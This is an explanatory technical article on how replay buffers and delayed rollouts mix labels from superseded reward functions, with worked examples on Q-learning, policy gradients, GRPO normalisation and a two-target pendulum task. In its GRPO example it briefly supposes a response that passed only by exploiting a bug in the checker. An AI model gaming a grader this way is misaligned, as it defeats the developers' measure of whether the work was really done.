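# Experience Replay and Stale Rollouts When the Reward Changes During Training

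## Background: stored experience, changing rewards and two kinds of staleness

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Experience replay stores past attempts with their scores and trains on them more than once. Developers also change reward functions during training, sometimes by plan and sometimes because they have found a mistake. When both happen in one run, some stored attempts have scores that the current reward function would not give them. It can then be unclear which reward the finished policy learned from.

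The published record of a training run may not list every reward change. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the single ten-month training run that produced OpenAI Five, the agent that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. During the run, engineers changed the reward structure, the network and the game rules. The paper's table of changes has about fifteen entries, but it omits adjustments to the weights of individual rewards, which the engineers classed as minor.

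### Basic terms

Take a delivery robot that can reach a mail room either through a busy lobby or along a back corridor. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. A *reward* is the number it receives after an action: here, 10 points for a delivery and minus 1 for every minute on the way. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

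$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), a two-minute trip through the lobby has a return of 8 and a five-minute trip by the corridor has a return of 5. The *value function* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. At the fork, $Q$ is 8 for the lobby and 5 for the corridor, so a robot that has learned these values goes through the lobby.

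Now the building manager adds a 5-point penalty for entering the lobby. The lobby trip's reward falls from 8 to 3, so the corridor becomes the better choice, but the robot's records from before the change still show 8 for the lobby. A *reward version* is one particular state of the reward function, reward model or grader during a run. The version without the penalty is now a *superseded reward*.

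Whether those records matter depends partly on the learning method. On-policy methods learn from attempts by the current policy and then discard them. Off-policy methods can also learn from attempts by earlier policies or by another system. The distinction is a little blurred in practice. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts PPO, the method behind OpenAI Five, as on-policy, although PPO takes several update steps on each batch and the policy has already moved away from the one that produced the data by the end of them.

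### What a replay buffer stores, and how old it gets

A *replay buffer* is a store of past experience from which the learner draws its training batches. The classic version holds transitions: a state, the action taken there, the reward that followed and the next state, or $(s, a, r, s')$. Q-learning, the standard off-policy method, moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

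The second term comes from the current network, while the first, $r$, is read from storage. Here $r$ is the transition's *label*, meaning any reward or advantage stored with a piece of experience. For the robot, the stored label for stepping into the lobby is −1, but the new reward version would give −6.

Replay lets a learner use each transition many times, which saves costly interaction with the environment. It also steadies training, because a random draw from a large buffer breaks up the correlation between one moment and the next. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, gave the definitions that are still useful for reasoning about its age. The *capacity* is the number of transitions the buffer holds. The *age* of a transition is the number of gradient updates since the agent generated it. The *replay ratio* is the number of gradient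 updates per new transition. In a first-in-first-out (FIFO) buffer, which discards its oldest entry when full, the three fit together:

$$\text{age of oldest transition} = \text{capacity} \times \text{replay ratio}.$$

DQN, the Atari-playing agent that made replay popular, kept a million transitions in its buffer and updated once every four steps, a ratio of 0.25 updates per step, so its oldest data were 250,000 updates old. Ratios have risen since, and *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) describes 4 or more as common among top-performing agents. At a ratio of 4, the oldest data in a buffer of the same size are four million updates old.

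After the reward changes, a full buffer needs a million new transitions to replace every label from the old reward, whatever the replay ratio, but a learner at ratio 4 makes sixteen times as many updates in that time as DQN did. The share of old labels falls steadily from all of the buffer to none of it, so under uniform sampling about half of the transitions the learner draws during that period carry the old reward.

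A smaller buffer would clear faster, but holding less data can lower performance. Fedus and colleagues trained Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, on 14 Atari games while varying capacity and age separately. With capacity fixed at a million, cutting the age of the oldest policy from 250,000 updates to 25,000 raised the median score by 16.9%, and letting it grow to 2.5 million lowered the score by 56.8%. With age fixed at 250,000, growing the buffer tenfold raised the score by 18.3%. Newer data did not help at the largest capacity in two games with very rare rewards, where agents that sampled only from the newest policies seemed unable to find the reward. The scoring rules of these games never changed, so the experiments measure the effect of old behaviour but not of outdated rewards.

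### How a language model learns from scored responses

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and an action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the response, from a learned reward model, a rule-based checker or another model acting as judge. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, here a full response to a prompt. *DORA* (2026), which presents a training system, divides each training step into three stages: the model generates responses, the system computes their rewards, and the trainer updates the model.

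GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, turns the rewards into training signals without a separate value network. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, the grader gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and response $i$ receives the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

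In the basic version, every token in the response gets this same number. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning it scored above its group's mean, and less likely if its advantage is negative. The formula in *OR Else* (2026) includes a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero when all the scores are equal.

Suppose four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A developer then finds that the second response passed only by exploiting a bug in the checker. Under the patched checker the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages become about +1.73 for the first response and −0.58 for each of the others. The first response's advantage has changed even though its score has not. Correcting a stored GRPO advantage therefore requires rescoring the whole group.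 But a new grader that adds the same amount to every score leaves all the advantages unchanged.

In synchronous training, the trainer waits until every response in the batch is complete. Some responses take far longer than others, so expensive hardware sits idle. Asynchronous training lets generation continue with a slightly old copy of the model while the trainer updates the current one. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this the standard way to scale reinforcement learning for language models.

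### Policy lag and reward lag

*Policy lag* is the number of policy updates between generating a rollout and training on it. A long response may span several updates, so Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, average over its tokens. If version $v_t$ of the policy produced token $t$ of a $T$-token response, and the trainer uses the response at step $j$, the lag is

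$$\bar{k} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(j - v_t).$$

A response's lag can be split into the part that builds up during generation and the part that builds up while the finished response waits in a pool. Suppose version 40 of the model writes the first half of a response, version 42 writes the second half, and the trainer uses it at step 45. The generation lag is 1 update on average, the waiting lag is 3, and the total is 4.

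Policy lag can seriously harm training. Early in the Dota 2 project, workers sent data only after a game ended, so it could arrive several hours and thousands of gradient steps late, and the resulting gradients were "often useless or destructive". Later tests found that a lag of about eight parameter versions, a few minutes in a run of many months, slowed learning significantly. However, the age of data only roughly predicts how much harm it does. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) measured how far the current policy had drifted from the one that generated each stored group of responses. Older groups failed the drift test more often, but some of the newest also failed.

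*Reward lag* is the number of reward versions between scoring a rollout and training on it, and it can differ sharply from policy lag. For example, a team might install a new grader at update 1,000 and train on two responses at that update. Policy version 999 generated the first, and the old grader scored it. Its policy lag is 1, about as low as it gets in asynchronous training, but its score is already out of date. Policy version 900 generated the second, but only the new grader scored it, so its policy lag is 100 and its reward lag is zero.

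The usual correction for policy lag is the *importance ratio*, the current policy's probability of an action divided by that of the policy that generated it. The ratio doesn't include the reward, so it can't correct for a reward change. A hard cap on policy lag does help indirectly. If the trainer accepts nothing older than $K$ updates, and each response is scored after it is written, the last superseded label is gone $K$ updates after the change. In a classical buffer 250,000 updates deep, superseded labels can remain for that many updates.

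### How rewards change in practice

Some rewards change because the grader is a model that keeps learning. *DeepSeekMath* tried an iterative form of GRPO because an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise the current policy. Each round trained the reward model further on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of historical data, and then continued training the policy against the updated reward model. The historical data help the reward model retain what it learned earlier; the policy does not train on them. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that periodically retraining the reward model violates standard algorithms' assumption of a fixed reward function, but that these algorithms often work anyway with little or no modification.

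Developers also change rewards by hand. They may rewrite the rubric that a model judge applies, patch a checker that accepted wrong answers, or sometimes remove a whole reward term. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasing use of goblin metaphors to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally scored such metaphors highly. OpenAI removed that reward signal.

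Then there are rewards that change on a schedule. OpenAI Five had a "team spirit" setting $\tau$, which blended each hero's own reward $\rho_i$ with the team average $\bar\rho$:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho.$$

If one of five heroes earns 1 point and the rest earn nothing, that hero's reward is 1 at $\tau = 0$ and 0.2 at $\tau = 1$. The engineers raised $\tau$ to 1 over the run. Length limits can also change during training. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response over a token limit and tightens the limit from round to round, so a correct answer that received full reward in one round can receive none in the next.

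A bonus can decay without leaving stale labels behind. OpenAI Five also had a bonus for randomness in the policy to encourage exploration, and the engineers lowered it during training. The bonus was part of the loss function, and the trainer recomputed it at each update, so no outdated values were stored.

### Three places where an old reward can persist

The most obvious source of staleness is the *stored label*. Old labels and the experience around them can matter for a long time when nothing leaves the buffer. In one experiment in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), learners spent 2,000 generations in a sandbox that rewarded only task completion, then 20,000 learning from humans, who discouraged certain violations. A network that replayed its full history still committed those violations with a probability of about 0.1. This is close to the sandbox's share of the total experience by then,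 one eleventh, as would be expected if the network averaged over its history. When the order was reversed and learning from humans came first, a simple learner trained only on the newest observation adapted rapidly.

An old reward can also keep affecting training through the stored behaviour, even after someone deletes or corrects every score. The robot spent months in the lobby because the first reward version favoured it, so its buffer holds thousands of lobby trips and perhaps a handful from the corridor. New labels would make each record accurate but would not add any corridor trips. The effect can be more direct with language models, because developers sometimes train the next model to imitate generated responses. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned them more than its predecessor did.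 GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so we can't separate the effect of the reused responses from other influences, but the case makes it very plausible that those responses contributed.

The third place is the network's weights, which accumulate the effects of every update so far and don't change when the buffer is emptied. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) periodically reinitialises the last few layers of an agent's network while keeping the replay buffer intact. For one agent, SPR, this raised the interquartile mean score from 0.380 to 0.478. Since the agent kept its data, the problem lay in what the network had learned from the early data.

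Those rewards were constant, and there is less evidence about what happens to a model's weights after the objective changes. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) trained language models with DPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and varied $\beta$, which controls how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. Models trained for 200 steps at $\beta = 0.02$ and then 200 at 0.01 did worse on logic than models trained for only 200 steps at 0.01 (−0.12 against +0.29, over five seeds). But the experiment changed $\beta$ rather than the reward, and the first group also trained for twice as many steps, which could explain some of the gap.

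OpenAI Five is closer to the case in question. Its engineers aimed for a policy lag of at most one version and for using each sample about once, so almost no old reward labels stayed in the training data. After the ten-month run, they trained a second agent from scratch under the final settings alone. With about a fifth of the computation, it won over 98% of its games against the original, which had levelled off at a lower skill. The rules, the network and the reward had all changed during the first run, so it is unknown how much of the shortfall came from the reward. Any influence of the earlier months on the first agent persisted mostly through its weights.

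## A worked example: what a learner fits when its data carry two rewards

After a reward change, a replay buffer can hold two different labels for the same action in the same state. A value network outputs only one number for that action, so if it trains on squared error, it learns the average of the labels. The action with the highest average can be one that neither reward version ranks first.

### The effective reward

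Suppose the buffer holds $n$ records of action $a$ in state $s$, with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and the learner looks for the single prediction $f$ with the smallest total squared error. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{d}{df}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f-y_i)^2 = 2\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f-y_i) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i .$$

The best prediction is the mean label. To see which reward this mean expresses, we can sort the labels by version. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) numbers reward functions in the order they apply: $R_0$ up to step $T_0$, $R_1$ from there to $T_1$, and so on. Write $r_k$ for version $k$ and $w_k(s,a)$ for its share of the stored records of that action in that state. The mean label is then

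$$\bar r(s,a) = \sum_k w_k(s,a)\, r_k(s,a), \qquad \sum_k w_k(s,a) = 1 .$$

This is the *effective reward*. It does not depend on the order in which the records arrived, so a label from a million steps ago counts as much as the latest one.

If a fraction $w$ of an action's records carry the new reward and the rest carry the old one, the fitted average leaves a mean squared error of $w(1-w)(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})^2$. A training loss that stays high only on actions whose reward has changed therefore suggests mixed labels, although a noisy reward would produce the same pattern. The learner fits the average because the loss is squared error. Absolute error would give the median label, which jumps from the old reward to the new one when more than half of the labels are new.

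The shares $w_k$ usually differ between states and between actions, because each depends on how often the policies of the time went there. If version $k$ applied for $N_k$ steps, and the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ on a fraction $\mu_k(s,a)$ of them, then in a buffer that keeps everything

$$w_k(s,a) = \frac{N_k\,\mu_k(s,a)}{\sum_j N_j\,\mu_j(s,a)} .$$

This can do odd things to a ranking. Suppose the delivery robot's building has an east lobby, which costs 1 point to enter, and a west lobby, which costs 2. The manager's 5-point penalty applies to both, so the labels go from −1 to −6 for the east lobby and from −2 to −7 for the west. The east lobby is one point better under either version, and it would be one point better under any fixed mixture of them. But if 90% of the east lobby's records are new and only 10% of the west lobby's are, the effective rewards are

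$$\bar r(\text{east}) = 0.1(-1)+0.9(-6) = -5.5, \qquad \bar r(\text{west}) = 0.9(-2)+0.1(-7) = -2.5 .$$

The robot now prefers the west lobby by three points. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. So we can't always describe a mixed buffer as "70% new reward, 30% old reward", because the mixture can differ for every action.

So far each record has had the same influence. If the learner draws some records more often than others, $w_k$ becomes the version's share of the draws. Prioritised replay, for example, draws records with large prediction errors more often, and once the estimate is close to the new reward, those are the records with old labels. If an action's label changed from 1 to 0 and 90% of its records are new, the mean label is 0.1, but the estimate of a learner that samples in proportion to the error, with no correction, would settle at 0.25. Implementations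 normally apply a correcting weight, and *GB-DQN* (2025), which combines error-based priority with a preference for recent records, includes one.

### From one-step rewards to Q-values

Most agents are trained to maximize reward beyond the next step as well. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes fitted Q-iteration, which turns value learning into a series of regressions. In each round, the input is $(s,a)$ and the target is $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is the previous round's estimate of the next state's value. Because the stored $r$ is simply added to the target, the regression averages the two rewards as before.

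Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, proved a result that shows where this ends up. They considered Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state and action, sampling from a fixed buffer. It converges to the optimal values of the environment that the buffer describes, in which the transition probabilities are the frequencies in the stored data. Their reward function never changes, but the same argument covers conflicting labels if we replace the reward by its average:

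$$\bar Q(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_{\mathcal B}(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} \bar Q(s',a') ,$$

where $p_{\mathcal B}$ is the frequency in the buffer $\mathcal B$. So the learner finds the best policy for the effective reward. It does not find an average of the best policies for the separate versions, which would be a different thing.

*GB-DQN* notes that Q-learning needs no explicit correction for data from outdated policies. Its target is the same whichever policy chose the action, but it includes the reward stored with that action.

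Neural networks weaken the result in two ways. First, similar states share weights, so labels for one action can shift the estimate for another, and fitted Q-iteration may oscillate indefinitely. Second, actions missing from the buffer have no mean label to fit. Fujimoto and colleagues found that the network's estimates for these actions can be very wrong, and in their experiments a standard agent did much worse than the agent that had collected its data.

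### Three actions and two reward versions

Consider a choice between three actions, with no later steps. The old reward gives 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.6 for C. The new one gives 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.6 for C. Suppose for now that every action has the same share $w$ of new labels. The effective rewards are

$$\bar r(A) = 1-w, \qquad \bar r(B) = w, \qquad \bar r(C) = 0.6 .$$

| Action | Old reward | New reward | $w=0.3$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=0.7$ |
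|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | **0.7** | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | **0.7** |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** | 0.6 |

C beats A when $w > 0.4$ and beats B when $w < 0.6$. Between those values the learner picks C, which is second-best under both versions. If C were worth $c$ instead of 0.6, the learner would pick it when $1-c < w < c$, which is possible only if $c > 0.5$.

Under the new reward, C earns 0.6 per step and A earns nothing, so a learner that moves from A to C has improved. While the compromise lasts, the learner still earns 0.4 less per step than it would by choosing B.

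Earlier decisions can also go wrong. The learner values reaching this choice at $\max(1-w,\, w,\, 0.6)$, which falls from 1 to 0.6 and then returns to 1 as $w$ rises from 0 to 1. Suppose that one step earlier it could take a guaranteed reward of 0.8 instead. Under either version of the reward, it would do better to go on to the three actions, because one of them gives 1. But the learner takes the 0.8 whenever $w$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. If it never goes on, it collects no new labels for the three actions, and $w$ stops changing.

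### A greedy learner that never finds B

The equal shares in the table depend on the learner continuing to try every action. A different learner always chooses the action with the highest estimate. It never discards records, and it starts with 100 old ones for each action, which give estimates of 1, 0 and 0.6.

The learner chooses A and receives the new label, 0. After $n$ such attempts, its estimate for A is $100/(100+n)$, which is 0.602 at $n = 66$ and 0.599 at $n = 67$, so it then switches to C. Every new C label is 0.6, the same as the old ones, so its estimate for C stays at 0.6. Its estimate for B stays at 0, because B has 100 old labels of 0 and no new ones. The learner therefore chooses C indefinitely and never tries B, which is now the best action.

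Random exploration would eventually solve this, but slowly. B's estimate after $n$ new labels is $n/(100+n)$, which passes 0.6 at the 151st label. A learner that acts at random 10% of the time tries B about once in 30 steps, so it needs around 4,500 steps to prefer B, whereas it needed only 67 labels to switch away from A.

Eviction alone doesn't help the greedy learner find B. With a FIFO buffer of 300 records, in which the three actions start evenly interleaved, the learner leaves A after 55 new samples, slightly sooner than before. But after 300 steps the buffer holds no records of B. Eviction has removed the false labels without adding correct ones, so a network last trained to predict 0 for B may well keep predicting 0.

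Relabelling the 300 original records with the new reward gives estimates of 0, 1 and 0.6 for A, B and C, so the learner switches to B at once, without any new interaction. This works here because the buffer already contains attempts at B. Without them, the learner would choose C.

*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) shows that this trap is general in repeated choices of this kind. When rewards are fixed, good algorithms test the inferior actions less and less often, so over $T$ steps they lose only on the order of $\log T$ in reward compared with always choosing the best action. The paper proves that if rewards can change abruptly, any such algorithm can lose at least on the order of $T/\log T$, which is close to a constant loss on every step. One of its remedies averages rewards over only the last $\tau$ plays and adds a bonus to actions with few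 plays in that window. B would then become attractive again as its old records dropped out.

### How long the mixture lasts

How long a learner spends between two rewards depends on how its data age. Assume again that it samples all actions at steady rates. In a FIFO buffer that spans $W$ steps, the new share $m$ steps after a sudden change is

$$w = \frac{m}{W} \qquad (0 \le m \le W),$$

so the learner in the three-action example prefers C from $m = 0.4W$ to $m = 0.6W$. With a million-transition buffer filled at one transition per step, this lasts from step 400,000 to step 600,000.

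Some rewards drift gradually, such as a penalty that rises a little at every step. If the reward grows by $g$ per step and the learner averages the last $W$ versions equally, it fits

$$\frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=0}^{W-1}(r_t - g\,j) = r_t - g\,\frac{W-1}{2} .$$

That is exactly the reward from $(W-1)/2$ steps ago. DSPRelated's *Running Sum Lowpass Filter* gives the same delay for a moving average in signal processing, $(N-1)/2$ for $N$ samples. Under steady drift, then, averaging has the same effect as a delay, and the learner tracks the changing reward about half a buffer late.

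A queue that delivers every rollout exactly $K$ steps late also causes a delay, but it never mixes labels from before and after a change.

| How the data age | New share $m$ steps after a sudden change | Lag under steady drift |
|---|---|---|
| FIFO buffer spanning $W$ steps | $m/W$, reaching 1 at $m=W$ | $(W-1)/2$ steps |
| Nothing discarded, $N$ steps stored before the change | $m/(N+m)$, never reaching 1 | about half the run so far |
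| Every rollout exactly $K$ steps old | 0 until step $K$, then 1 | $K$ steps |

Under steady drift, a learner with a 1,001-step buffer is indistinguishable from one with a fixed lag of 500 steps. After a sudden change, the delayed learner gets only old labels for 500 steps and only new ones after that, while the buffered learner gets a mix of both for about 1,000 steps.

Even with a pure delay, the learner can favor the compromise for a while, because its estimates take time to move. If each update moves an estimate 1% of the way to its label, and every update covers all three actions, C has the highest estimate from the 51st update with new labels to the 91st. The learning rate sets the length of this interval, and a larger buffer wouldn't extend it.

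A buffer does worst when the reward keeps switching back and forth. Suppose the two versions alternate every $W/2$ steps. The buffer always spans one full cycle, so half its data come from each version, and the learner prefers C for as long as the alternation continues. A learner with a much shorter buffer would spend most of its time on A or B, whichever was better under the current reward.

### Policy gradients: the ratio cancels the old policy and keeps the old reward

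Policy-gradient methods don't need to estimate a value for each action. They adjust the probability of sampled responses in proportion to their labels. Say an older policy $\beta$ generated response $y$ to some prompt, version $k$ scored it, and the trainer is now updating policy $\pi$. With the exact importance ratio $\pi(y)/\beta(y)$, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\beta}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\beta(y)}\, r_k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right] = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r_k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_k(y)] .$$

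The old policy $\beta$ cancels and $r_k$ stays. If version $k$ scored a share $w_k$ of the batch's responses to this prompt, the whole batch gives

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_k w_k\, r_k(y)\Big] .$$

So training optimizes the policy for the batch-weighted mixture of rewards, even though the correction for policy lag is perfect. For example, if the old policy chose A 90% of the time and the current one chooses it 30% of the time, a record of A with an old label of 1 gets a weight of 1/3. That weight would be right if A still earned a reward of 1, but A now earns 0.

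Unlike regression, exact ratios give every response to a prompt the same mixture weights, however often each old policy produced it. The reversal between the two lobbies therefore couldn't happen at a single decision, although the weights may still differ from prompt to prompt. This holds only if each old policy gave some probability to every response that the current policy might produce. The greedy learner fails that condition because it never generates B. If the trainer omits or clips the ratios, the weights depend on the response again.

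### What GRPO's normalisation changes

GRPO stores an advantage instead of a raw score. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) writes the objective with the probability ratio and the advantage as separate factors. The trainer recomputes the ratio as the policy changes but keeps the advantage computed from the original scores. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) defines the advantage in off-policy GRPO using the mean and standard deviation of rewards under the older sampling policy. A stored advantage can therefore rely on outdated scores and on an outdated mean and standard deviation.

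Subtracting the group's mean barely affects the argument above. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that it only scales the expected gradient by a constant factor, $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ responses, which the learning rate can absorb. Dividing by the standard deviation does change the objective. For pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success probability $p$. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) likewise finds that GRPO optimises a rescaled success probability that still rises whenever $p$ does. This rescaling doesn't move the optimum when there is one prompt and one reward version, but with two versions it changes how much weight each one gets.

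Suppose a group has three responses, one each of A, B and C. The old grader marked out of 10, and the new one marks out of 1. The batch contains the group twice, once with each set of scores.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old score | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| New score | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average score | 5 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Old advantage | +1.14 | −1.30 | +0.16 |
| New advantage | −1.30 | +1.14 | +0.16 |
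| Average advantage | −0.08 | −0.08 | +0.16 |

A plain policy gradient would follow the average score and favour A, because the old grader's larger numbers dominate the average. GRPO favours C. *Plan-R1* (2025) describes the cause, a hidden weight of $1/\sigma$ on each group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here $\sigma$ is 4.11 for the old scores and 0.411 for the new ones, so the weights exactly cancel the difference in scale. A developer would often want this, because it stops an old grader from dominating just because it used bigger numbers.

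The order of averaging and normalising also matters. With both graders on a scale of 0 to 1, C's advantage is +1.41 if we average the scores and then normalise, but only +0.16 if we normalise first, as in the table. Liu and colleagues deliberately normalise each reward separately for models that pursue several rewards at once, and *BalCapRL* (2026) points out that responses with equal total reward then need not get equal advantages. A trainer that replays old groups next to new ones does the same kind of separate normalisation, intentionally or not.

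For pass-or-fail graders, Bay and Yearick give an exact formula for the size of the effect. If $k$ of $G$ responses pass, the group's update has the direction "passing responses minus failing ones" and the multiplier

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G} .$$

The variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so its multiplier is $\sigma^2$. Suppose a lenient old checker passed 9 of 10 responses and a patched one passes 5 of 10. Under GRPO, the multipliers are 0.3 and 0.5, so the old group's multiplier is 60% of the new group's. Under Dr. GRPO, they are 0.09 and 0.25, so it is only 36%. In this case, normalisation gives the old reward more influence relative to the new one.

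A group in which every response gets the same score has no influence. If the policy passed the old checker 95% of the time, about 66% of its groups of eight would have identical scores. Old data can therefore be harmless when the policy had nearly mastered the old task.

The case is more awkward when two graders score different responses *within* one group. Suppose four responses are equally good, but the old grader gives such answers 0.8 and the new one gives them 0.6. If each grader scores two of them, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training pushes the policy towards whatever the first two have in common. A gap of 0.01 between the graders would produce the same advantages as a gap of 0.2, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the size of the gap. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves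 that disturbing one reward, however strongly, cannot push any advantage in the group above $\sqrt{G-1}$. This bound limits the damage from a single extreme score but not from small, systematic differences between graders, so it seems safest never to split a group across reward versions.

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that normalisation moves the point where training settles. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examined a reward with a bonus for diverse answers. For one group size, the calculated probability of the best answer at the end of training was 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division ended at 0.695. The experiment doesn't test stale labels, because the reward rule stayed the same throughout.

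### An actor that averages old advantages on purpose

Averaging over old labels can also be the whole point of a method. Peng, Gordon and Brantley (2026), in *Policy as Data*, present RDA2C, short for Regularized Dual Averaging Actor Critic. Here an action's advantage is how much better it is than the current policy's average behaviour in that state, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. In each round the current policy collects experience, and a *critic*, a network that estimates values, gives each action an advantage label. The labels go into a FIFO buffer. A second network, $Z$, then fits everything in the buffer by regression, and the next policy follows directly from it:

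$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s) \propto \exp\!\big(Z(s,a)/\alpha_t\big) .$$

The temperature $\alpha_t$ controls how random the policy is.

The reasoning comes from *dual averaging*, an older optimisation method. Methods such as PPO take a step from the latest policy, so earlier feedback survives only through its effect on the weights. Dual averaging keeps the feedback from every round, averages it with equal weight and chooses the best policy for that average, with a term that favours randomness. An old advantage is then one of the observations that define the objective, as important as the newest. In RDA2C the regression does the averaging. With accurate labels and squared error, it fits the conditional mean

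$$Z_t(s,a) = \frac{\sum_k \mu_k(s,a)\,A_k(s,a)}{\sum_k \mu_k(s,a)} ,$$

where $k$ runs over the recent rounds in the buffer and $\mu_k(s,a)$ is how often round $k$'s policy visited that state and took that action. This has the same form as $\bar r$, with advantages in place of rewards. The weights vary by state and action here as well.

Peng and colleagues tested how much history to keep by comparing two buffer sizes on eight simulated robot-control tasks. One buffer held 2,048 labels, exactly one round, and the other held 50,000, about 24 rounds. The larger buffer did better on seven of the eight tasks, raising the average return from 500 to 3,768 on Humanoid and from 884 to 2,831 on Ant. Because the comparison changed only how long labels stayed in the buffer, it is good evidence that the averaging itself helped.

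Longer windows did not always give better results. The Atari experiments compared windows of 300,000, 500,000, 700,000 and 1,000,000 frames on twelve games. The return on Asterix fell steadily from 5,448 at the shortest window to 4,122 at the longest. On Seaquest it rose from 5,484 at the shortest window to 14,158 at 500,000 frames, then stayed near that level. There was also no consistent best size in a separate sweep on five control tasks, which used a different kind of critic. Some of the differences in that sweep are hard to interpret because scores varied a lot between repeated runs.

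Their theory explains why an intermediate window could be best. If the window grows as $t^{\zeta}$ with the number of rounds $t$, the error from noisy labels shrinks as $t^{-\zeta/2}$, while the error from outdated labels shrinks as $t^{\zeta-1}$. The two rates are equal at $\zeta = 2/3$. The sweeps fit this trade-off qualitatively but don't measure the exponent.

All of this work uses a fixed reward function. The advantage estimates in RDA2C's buffer still go stale, because the policy they are measured against changes. An action worth 0.6 has an advantage of +0.4 when the policy averages 0.2, and −0.4 once the policy averages 1. The theory keeps this error small by assuming that the policy changes more and more slowly, which limits how much advantages can change from one round to the next. A new reward version could change them by any amount in a single round, even if the policy had barely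 changed.

The theory also requires the buffered policies to have tried every action in the states that matter. The exponential formula guarantees this in principle, because it gives every action some probability. But at a temperature of 0.05, an action whose score is 1 below the best gets about two billionths of the best action's probability, so action B would be in much the same position as with the greedy learner.

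If we changed the reward under RDA2C and all three actions kept receiving labels at equal rates, the three-action calculation would apply directly. Each advantage subtracts the same policy average from every action in a state, so averaging preserves the order given by $\bar r$. With the 24-round buffer, the policy would favour C from roughly the 10th to the 15th round after the change, and the last old label would leave the buffer after about 24 rounds.

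## Conflicting goals in one buffer, and telling the learner which reward applies

*Same State, Different Task* (Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) tested a mixed replay buffer in continual learning, where an agent trains on several tasks in turn. The two tasks set target positions on opposite sides for a simulated pendulum, and one buffer kept the experience from both. The agent learned to hold the pendulum halfway between the targets.

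### A pendulum with two targets

The standard pendulum task rewards an agent for balancing the pendulum upright, at 0°. Kessler and colleagues created two tasks by moving the target to +90° in one and −90° in the other. They switched between the tasks every 20,000 environment steps until the agent had trained on each one three times. They trained the agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method for continuous actions, and reported results over ten random seeds.

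The baseline agent, Exp Replay, used a single policy for both tasks. Its buffer could hold a million transitions and the run lasted 120,000 steps, so it never discarded anything. By the end of the second phase, each task had supplied half of the stored transitions, and from then on the first task's share stayed between one half and two thirds. The agent settled near 0°, which is a poor position in both tasks.

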